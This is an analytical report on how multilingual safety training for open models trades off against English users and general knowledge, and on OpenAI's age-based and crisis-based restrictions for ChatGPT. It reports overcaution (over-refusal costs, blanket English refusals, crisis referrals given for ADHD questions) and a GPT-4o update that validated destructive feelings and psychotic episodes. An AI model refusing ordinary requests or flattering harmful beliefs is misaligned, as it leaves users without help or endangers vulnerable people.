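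### English usually became safer too

The table shows one model for each method, except refusal training, which has two model sizes. All figures are percentages. For refusal training, "before" means training in English only and "after" means training in all 12 languages. For the other methods, "before" is the original model.

| Method and model | Unsafe responses, weak languages | Unsafe responses, English | General knowledge, average | Effect on safety |
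|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer swapping, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 → 31.4 | 10.2 → not given | 37.3 → 36.0 | Unknown for English |
| Weight editing, Qwen2.5 7B | 23.3 → 13.4 | 5.1 → 1.0 | 49.4 → 49.2 | Pareto improvement |
| Self-distillation, Llama 3 8B | 41.0 → 3.8 | 2.5 → 0.6 | 48.2 → 48.2 | Pareto improvement |
| Pathway training, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 → 8.3 | 14.6 → 1.3 | 51.9 → 51.4 | Pareto improvement |
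| Refusal training, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 → 6.0 | 0.9 → 1.2 | 52.4 → 52.0 | Loss for both |
| Refusal training, Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 72.9 → 72.7 | Pareto improvement |

The rows use different tests and different weak languages, so they don't show which method is best. Numbers with a "B" are model sizes in billions of weights.

Weight editing reduced unsafe answers in English in all seven models that Liang and colleagues tried, and English speakers sometimes gained more than the people the method was meant to help. In Qwen2.5 7B, it prevented about four fifths of the unsafe answers in English but only two fifths of those in Bengali. In two Llama models, answers in Hebrew became slightly less safe, with six or seven more unsafe answers to 313 requests.

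The Pareto improvements also depend on what researchers count as unsafe. Qin and colleagues count unintelligible and irrelevant answers as failures. After self-distillation, Qwen3-8B still failed on 67.6% of harmful requests in Swahili, but only 6.7% of its answers were harmful. The remaining failures, about 61% of answers, were mostly nonsense, so the failure rate greatly overstates how dangerous the model was, but the model was still nearly useless to Swahili speakers.

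The layer-swapping results are the hardest to interpret. Shin and Hwang used two automated judges, and for the original Llama model in Swahili, one rated 55.9% of responses unsafe and the other 14.7%. This gap is larger than any improvement from swapping layers. By the stricter judge, English safety training alone reduced unsafe responses more than merging models did, from an average of 46.0% to 24.2% across the four languages. But it also lowered the average knowledge score to 34.6%, compared with 36.0% after swapping.

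Their experiment also shows that ordinary training in a language can make a model less safe. The copies of Llama trained only on everyday instructions gave unsafe responses to 53.9% of harmful requests, up from 46.0%. For Qwen3, the rate rose from 41.4% to 51.9%. A developer who tries to make a model more fluent in Korean or Telugu could therefore make it more dangerous in that language, even if the new training material contains nothing harmful.

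### When English became less safe

The clearest losses in English come from older methods that Qin and colleagues and Miao and colleagues ran for comparison. The next table gives unsafe response rates in percent. Its last column shows how many times as much an unsafe answer in Swahili must count as one in English for a method to break even, if 90% of users speak English and 10% speak Swahili.

| Method and model | English | Swahili | Break-even weight |
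|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, Llama 3 8B | 2.5 → 5.4 | 69.5 → 14.9 | 0.5 |
| Training on safe answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 → 5.2 | 48.6 → 17.3 | 1.05 |
| SimPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 → 5.8 | 48.6 → 21.3 | 1.4 |
| Self-Defense, Llama 3 8B | 2.5 → 14.6 | 69.5 → 14.3 | 2.0 |
| Robust DPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 → 6.4 | 48.6 → 56.6 | Loss for both |
| CPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 → 22.9 | 37.8 → 67.0 | Loss for both |

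MPO trains a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as in English. Self-Defense prompts the model to check its own answer for harm, without any training. SimPO, robust DPO and CPO are forms of preference training.

The first four results are real but fairly modest trade-offs between English and Swahili. With MPO, the average improves even if every unsafe answer counts the same. The other three are justified only if an unsafe answer in Swahili counts about 1 to 2 times as much as one in English. That is close to the weight of 1.125 that justified option 2, and far below the 40.5 needed for option 3.

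The sharper trade-off was between weak languages. Self-Defense raised the unsafe response rate in Thai from 10.8% to 42.5% and doubled it in Bengali. MPO raised the Bengali rate from 14.0% to 22.2%. A developer who checked only Swahili, initially the worst-served language, would have missed these increases.

These losses may not be typical of the methods. Miao and colleagues found that MPO cut unsafe English responses in Llama 3.1 from 14.6% to 2.2%, and Liang and colleagues found improvements in English with all seven of their models. Training on safe answers worsened English results on one of Miao and colleagues' tests and slightly improved them on the other. Some of the changes are also small. The rise under MPO in Llama 3 is nine more failures in 315 requests. Researchers also have less reason to get the best results from a rival method than from their own.

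### Weak-language speakers can pay for their own safety

In several of the experiments, safety training took something from the weak-language speakers it was meant to help. Qin and colleagues tested Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge before and after different kinds of safety training:

| Training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 38.5 | 36.4 | 30.6 |
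| Direct preference optimization | 61.6 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 13.0 |
| Training on safe answers | 28.3 | 25.4 | 13.7 | 2.9 |
| Self-distillation | 62.5 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 30.5 |

Direct preference optimization lowered scores by less than one point in English and by 19 points in Swahili. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the very low scores probably mean the model often failed to give a valid answer. It may still have had the knowledge, but users could not have accessed it.

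Training Llama 3 on safe answers lowered its scores in every language tested. The same method raised Qwen3-8B's English score from 74.4% to 75.8% but lowered its Swahili score from 42.7% to 28.8%. A developer who checked only English would have missed the drop in Swahili.

A safe answer can also come in the wrong language. In the refusal-training study, the 8B model trained only in English gave fewer unsafe answers in weak languages than the one trained in all 12. But it often stopped replying in the user's language, with the share of such replies falling by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The researchers conclude that forcing small models to reply in the user's language can make them less safe. The 70B model nearly always replied in the right language with either training set.

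OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had the lowest unsafe response rates of the ready-made models in that study, usually refused with the same English sentence whatever language the user wrote in. An English refusal stops an attacker as well as a Latvian one would, but it gives someone who asks about self-harm and reads only Latvian no explanation and no way to find help.

### The cost that few studies report

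None of the five papers gives figures for over-refusal in its main text. Miao and colleagues tested for it but put the results in an appendix, and Qin and colleagues mention a test without giving its results. The tests of general ability are a poor substitute because they mostly consist of school mathematics and knowledge questions, which even a very cautious model is unlikely to refuse.

Refusal training may make the model refuse harmless questions that look dangerous. The training set contains only harmful requests, and the preferred answer is always a refusal, so it has no examples of answering a harmless question about, say, household chemicals. The researchers checked replies to 50 everyday prompts in each language, such as requests to rephrase a sentence, but those prompts don't look dangerous, so they don't test for this problem.

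Even a tiny rise in over-refusal could outweigh the gain in English. Suppose English speakers send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Self-distillation cut Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 2.5% to 0.6%, which would prevent about 19 unsafe answers here. If the same training made the model refuse an extra 0.1% of harmless requests, it would cause 999 needless refusals. The training would then be worthwhile in English only if an unsafe answer did more than about 50 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Help with a weapon easily meets that threshold, but mildly bad financial advice probably doesn't.

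The Pareto improvements in the first table are therefore improvements in safety with little or no measured loss of knowledge. To show that English speakers lose nothing overall, a developer would also have to compare how often the model refuses harmless but sensitive requests before and after the training, in English as well as in the weak languages.

### What causes the trade-offs and what removes them

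One possible cause is that a small model has limited room for new behavior. In the refusal-training study, adding 11 languages made the 8B model slightly less safe in English and clearly less safe in weak languages, while the 70B model improved in both. The larger training set had 12 times as many examples, so the small model's results weren't due to a lack of data. Model size is the most likely explanation, but the evidence is limited because the study included only one model of each size.

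Blunt training is another cause. Qin and colleagues tried showing the teacher a ready-made refusal in place of the English request and the instruction to reason. Llama 3's average knowledge score fell from 48.2% to 18.6%, and the model still failed on 11.6% of harmful requests, compared with 2.0% under the normal method. They suspect that the student learned to copy refusals without learning to recognize danger. If so, teaching a model why a request is harmful protects both its safety and its usefulness.

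Developers can also limit the damage by protecting ordinary behavior directly. When Liang and colleagues left out the harmless examples that restrain their edit, a small Llama model was just as safe, but its mathematics score fell from 18.4% to 11.0%. Changing fewer weights seems to help for the same reason. Miao and colleagues found that general abilities shifted most when they trained the whole model and stayed largely intact when they trained only the safety pathways.

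The choice of weights mattered less consistently. In Qwen3, training the safety pathways cut the average unsafe response rate from 28.1% to 8.3%, while training the same number of random weights cut it only to 26.9%. But in Llama 3.1, training random weights cut the rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, almost as low as training the entire model did. Much of the benefit in Llama 3.1 therefore came from the training examples rather than the choice of weights.

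Separate models offer the strongest protection for English speakers. Shin and Hwang make a new model for each weak language, so a developer could leave the English model unchanged. But the developer must then maintain, test and update many models, and correctly detect each user's language, which is difficult when people mix languages in one message.

### Money, examples and testers

Even when training one language doesn't harm another, both may compete for the same budget. The training is cheap at this scale. Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating answers with GPT-4o at $650 for training on safe answers and $1,200 for preference training. Self-distillation avoids that cost but takes longer to run, at 2.1 hours on one processor for Llama 3 compared with 1.35 for direct preference optimization. When each method was limited to half an hour, self-distillation still failed on only 2.7%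 of harmful requests, compared with 11.1% for direct preference optimization.

Training on weak-language examples may not be the best way to help speakers of those languages. The refusal-training researchers trained the 8B model on one language at a time. With 2,889 English examples, it gave unsafe answers to 0.9% of harmful requests in English and 6.2% in Latvian. With the same number of Latvian examples, the rates were 35.0% in English and 8.1% in Latvian. A developer who could use only one set would have protected both groups better with the English one, though Latvian speakers might have received some refusals in another language.

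That result does not carry over to the 70B model, which needed examples in many languages to become safe in the weak ones. But it may not need examples in every language. Miao and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on several languages, leaving out a different one each time, for five languages in total. On one test, the average unsafe response rate in the left-out language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

Testing is harder to share between languages, because safe results in Korean don't show that a model is safe in Swahili. Testing also requires people who can read the answers in the original language, and these studies had few. Qin and colleagues' annotators read English machine translations. Shin and Hwang had responses translated into Korean before people judged them. For Swahili, their two automated judges agreed with those people only 70% and 64% of the time. An hour of a Swahili speaker's time would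 probably reveal more than another hour of testing in English, where automated judges are more reliable and developers already test heavily. English speakers would lose the little extra assurance that another hour of English testing would have given them.

### From small open models to frontier models

All five methods changed models that anyone can download, with half a billion to 70 billion weights. Most of these models are from 2024 or 2025, and none was a frontier model even then. The more capable models of late 2026 should more easily learn safe behavior in several languages at once, and the best are already almost as knowledgeable in Yoruba as in English, so it is less likely that English speakers would lose much.

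They also leave less room for improvement. A method that cuts unsafe responses from 41% to 4% in a small model can't produce a similar improvement in a model that starts at 2%. Over-refusal then matters more, because a slight increase could cancel the benefit. The experiments apply better to the small, cheap models that many companies use in customer service, which still show wider differences between languages.

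Copying from English also assumes that English is the safest language, which was often untrue of xAI's Grok models. Qin and colleagues warn that a student can inherit or even amplify its teacher's failures. A developer whose model is less safe in English could copy from another strong language instead. When Qin and colleagues used Chinese as the source for Qwen3-8B, the average failure rate on harmful requests fell from 21.7% to 11.8%, close to the 10.0% they reached with English.

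## Restricting everyone to protect minors and users in crisis

In 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious for all users because a small share of them were in danger. It has since tried to identify the people at risk and apply the strictest rules only to them. This spares most users the extra caution, but the software that detects minors and people in distress makes mistakes and relies on monitoring how people use ChatGPT.

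### What OpenAI restricted, and for whom

The Decoder reports that OpenAI made its chatbot less emotional after young and vulnerable users began confiding in it as if it were a person. An update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 made the problem worse because the model began validating destructive feelings and even applauding psychotic episodes. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days.

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced separate rules for users under 18 in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025). Adults could ask for flirtatious conversation or for help with a story that depicts a suicide, but teenagers could not. If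 a teenager was considering suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent.

In October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". In the same post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, he said the company had now mitigated the serious problems and would relax the restrictions in most cases. Sherwood News quotes his plan to allow verified adults more content from December, including erotica. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had postponed that plan indefinitely by March 2026.

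Most of the later changes apply to particular users. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages and restricting accounts that seemed to belong to minors (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). In May it announced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can use in later conversations. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter rules, study tools and parental controls for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or seems to be under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

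### A few people with a lot to lose

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially. By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 0.15% estimate for possible suicidal planning or intent still held, about 1.5 million people a week were showing such signs.

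Over a year, the group could range from 0.15% of users, if the same people show these signs every week, to almost 8%, if different people show them each week.

The benefit of the restrictions to minors and users in crisis is harder to measure. OpenAI estimates that its autumn 2025 changes reduced by 65% the rate of answers about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its guidelines. On deliberately difficult test conversations, 91% of the new model's answers met the guidelines, up from 77%. These figures measure the model's answers, not their effect on users, so any estimate of lives saved is a guess.

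Suppose that restricting the model for a billion users prevents 150 deaths, one for every 10,000 of the 1.5 million users at risk, and that each person saved lives another 50 years. Divided among the other 998.5 million users, those years come to about four minutes each. Maximizing average well-being therefore favors the restriction if the other users lose less from it, on average, than they would from giving up four minutes of life. Over several months, a colder and more hesitant chatbot could easily make some users lose more than that and others nothing, so the average doesn't clearly favor either side.

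Giving priority to the worse-off raises the threshold only modestly. If a benefit to someone at risk counts five times as much, the others can each lose up to 20 minutes instead of four. The severity of the harm matters much more. If the restriction spared the same 150 people one miserable day instead of an early death, the four-minute threshold would fall to about a hundredth of a second. Doubling the number of people at risk would only double the threshold.

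Maximin favors the restriction however much the others lose, provided the people at risk are the worst off and remain so. Limited aggregation, under which small losses can't add up to outweigh a much larger one, also favors it if each other user loses only a little convenience. But some users lose more. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman revealed the heartbreaking truth behind its users’ attachment* quotes a user as saying of an earlier ChatGPT model, "This was great for my mental health". A lonely person who relied on the warmer model may have a claim strong enough to count against the restriction, even if most people's irritation does not.

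### Restricting only the users whom software flags

OpenAI could restrict only the users at risk if it could identify them all, but people in crisis are so rare that even accurate software flags many others by mistake. Suppose the software detects 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The table shows the result for a million users, 1,500 of them at risk. The last column shows how many times larger the benefit to a person at risk must be than the loss to another user to justify moving from the row above, if everyone is weighted equally.

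| | People at risk protected | Other users restricted | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict nobody | 0 | 0 | |
| Restrict flagged users | 1,350 | 9,985 | 7.4 |
| Restrict everyone | 1,500 | 998,500 | 6,590 |

About 88% of the flagged users are not at risk. Restricting only flagged users is still worthwhile, because it keeps 90% of the benefit of restricting everyone and avoids 99% of the loss. If no software could flag users, restricting everyone would be justified only if the benefit to each at-risk user were about 666 times as large as the loss to each other user.

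Under the earlier assumptions, the restriction gives each person at risk about 44 more hours of life on average. If every other user loses the equivalent of one minute, one person's gain is about 2,600 times another's loss. Restricting everyone is then better than restricting nobody, but restricting only flagged users is better still. If each loss were under 24 seconds, restricting everyone would be best, because it would also protect the 150 people the software misses. So when the harm is severe enough and the restriction mild enough, a developer should restrict everyone even if its detection software is good.

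OpenAI accepts false alarms for the same reason, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. It hasn't published the rate of false alarms, but *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives some evidence that they need not harm other users much. The May 2026 changes improved safe responses in difficult suicide and self-harm tests by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without safety summaries. These are OpenAI's own tests, and a comparison of everyday chats would probably miss an occasional wrong and upsetting intervention.

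### Mistakes about age

ChatGPT estimates a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is active and what age the user gave. When the estimate is uncertain, it applies the under-18 rules. These limit violent, sexual and romantic role play, depictions of self-harm, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. Adults placed under these rules by mistake can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

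OpenAI's announcement gave no error rates. In *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan cites a Wall Street Journal report that the software misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's account of the same report puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week. If the rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. The true number is probably lower, because minors who give their real age get the teen version automatically.

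Age detection can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in teen mode and objected to giving up privacy to get out of it, but the article gives no error rate. A 1% error rate among around 900 million adult users would restrict about nine million of them.

Targeting also makes it more dangerous to mistake a minor for an adult, because a 14-year-old who claims to be 30 can then get the freer adult version instead of the cautious model everyone would otherwise share. This may help explain why OpenAI's own well-being advisers, as The Decoder reports, unanimously opposed the planned adult mode.

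For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested whether ChatGPT's age software would detect a minor. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched to the teen version. A handful of new accounts can't establish an error rate, especially when the software relies partly on account history. But a user who says they are 13 should probably at least prompt an age check.

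### Mistakes about distress

The Institute also tested the alerts OpenAI sends to parents who have linked their account to their child's. On more than a dozen new accounts, testers posing as teenagers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, but the Institute doesn't say how many, so the results can't show how often working alerts fail. In longer testing, an account with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics produced two alerts, each within an hour.

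More alerts would not always be better. One of the Institute's fictional teenagers was a 14-year-old girl whose mother had died and whose father was abusive. The Institute counts the missing alert as a failure, but telling the father about her conversations could put a real girl in her position in greater danger.

The Institute had run the same mental health prompts before the teen version launched, and psychiatrists had marked 201 of them as needing a referral to a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT named a hotline.

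| Prompts that needed a referral | Before launch (%) | After launch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 201 | 33 | 23 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88 | 77 |
| Depression | 63 | 3 |
| Psychosis | 64 | 32 |
| Substance use | 4 | 58 |

The overall drop of ten points combines a near-total loss for depression with a large gain for substance use. The share of answers that offered any resource, including referrals to doctors and other professionals, fell only from 77% to 74%, and ChatGPT more often told the user to talk to a trusted adult. It also gave crisis referrals in answer to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, none of which needed one. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused any of this. But even when the software correctly identifies a user as a teenager, it can give too little help in one conversation and too much in another.

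### Why language is easier to target

A model can usually tell from a single message that someone is writing in Igbo, so a developer can improve its safeguards for Igbo alone, for instance with a separate component, without affecting English speakers. A person in crisis may be harder to identify. One of the Institute's testers, posing as a 13-year-old who wanted to cut herself more deeply, asked how to sharpen knives and said it was for cooking. Many people who really are cooking ask the same question. Minors also have a reason to pass as adults, whereas hardly anyone except an attacker gains by pretending to speak a language with weak safeguards.

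The difference also affects how a developer can justify restricting everyone. Someone who speaks only English won't become someone who speaks only Igbo, but almost anyone can go through a crisis. A restriction on everyone is therefore partly insurance, since some of the people it annoys may later need it. This argument doesn't work for rules about minors, because adults won't be minors again, though parents may accept the rules for their children's sake.

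### Too broad or too weak?

Critics who find the restrictions too broad object to being limited because of other people's problems, and to proving their age to a company that already knows a great deal about them. OpenAI partly agrees. In his September 2025 post, Altman called asking for identification "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one. The company also opposes shutting teenagers out. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares doing so to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until 18, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. This figure shows how many teenagers would lose something if they were shut out, but it doesn't measure how much they would lose.

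Others think OpenAI has done far too little. When Altman announced that the company would relax its restrictions, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether being "pretty restrictive" was why ChatGPT had been recommending that children harm and kill themselves. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fueled delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. OpenAI tends to offer averages as reassurance. In October 2026 it reported that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026), but 2% of 100 million underage users would be two million.

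Some of these critics accept targeting. Before the Institute tested the teen version, two of its experts, Torney and Radesky, wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that separate versions for minors were the right direction. They asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age and how often its alerts fail. Without those rates, outsiders cannot tell whether targeting protects enough people to justify relaxing the rules for everyone else.

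After the tests, Fowler, who works with the Institute, called on OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. On its own, an adults-only rule would do little for teenagers who lie about their age, and it could push honest ones to lie and lose the protections they have now. Fowler therefore also wants OpenAI to identify teenagers faster or check ages more strictly. Checking everyone would require about nine adults to prove their age for every minor it protected. Most of those adults would lose a minute and a little privacy. The loss would be much greater for someone who asks ChatGPT about an illness they are hiding from an employer, or about being gay in a country where that is a crime.
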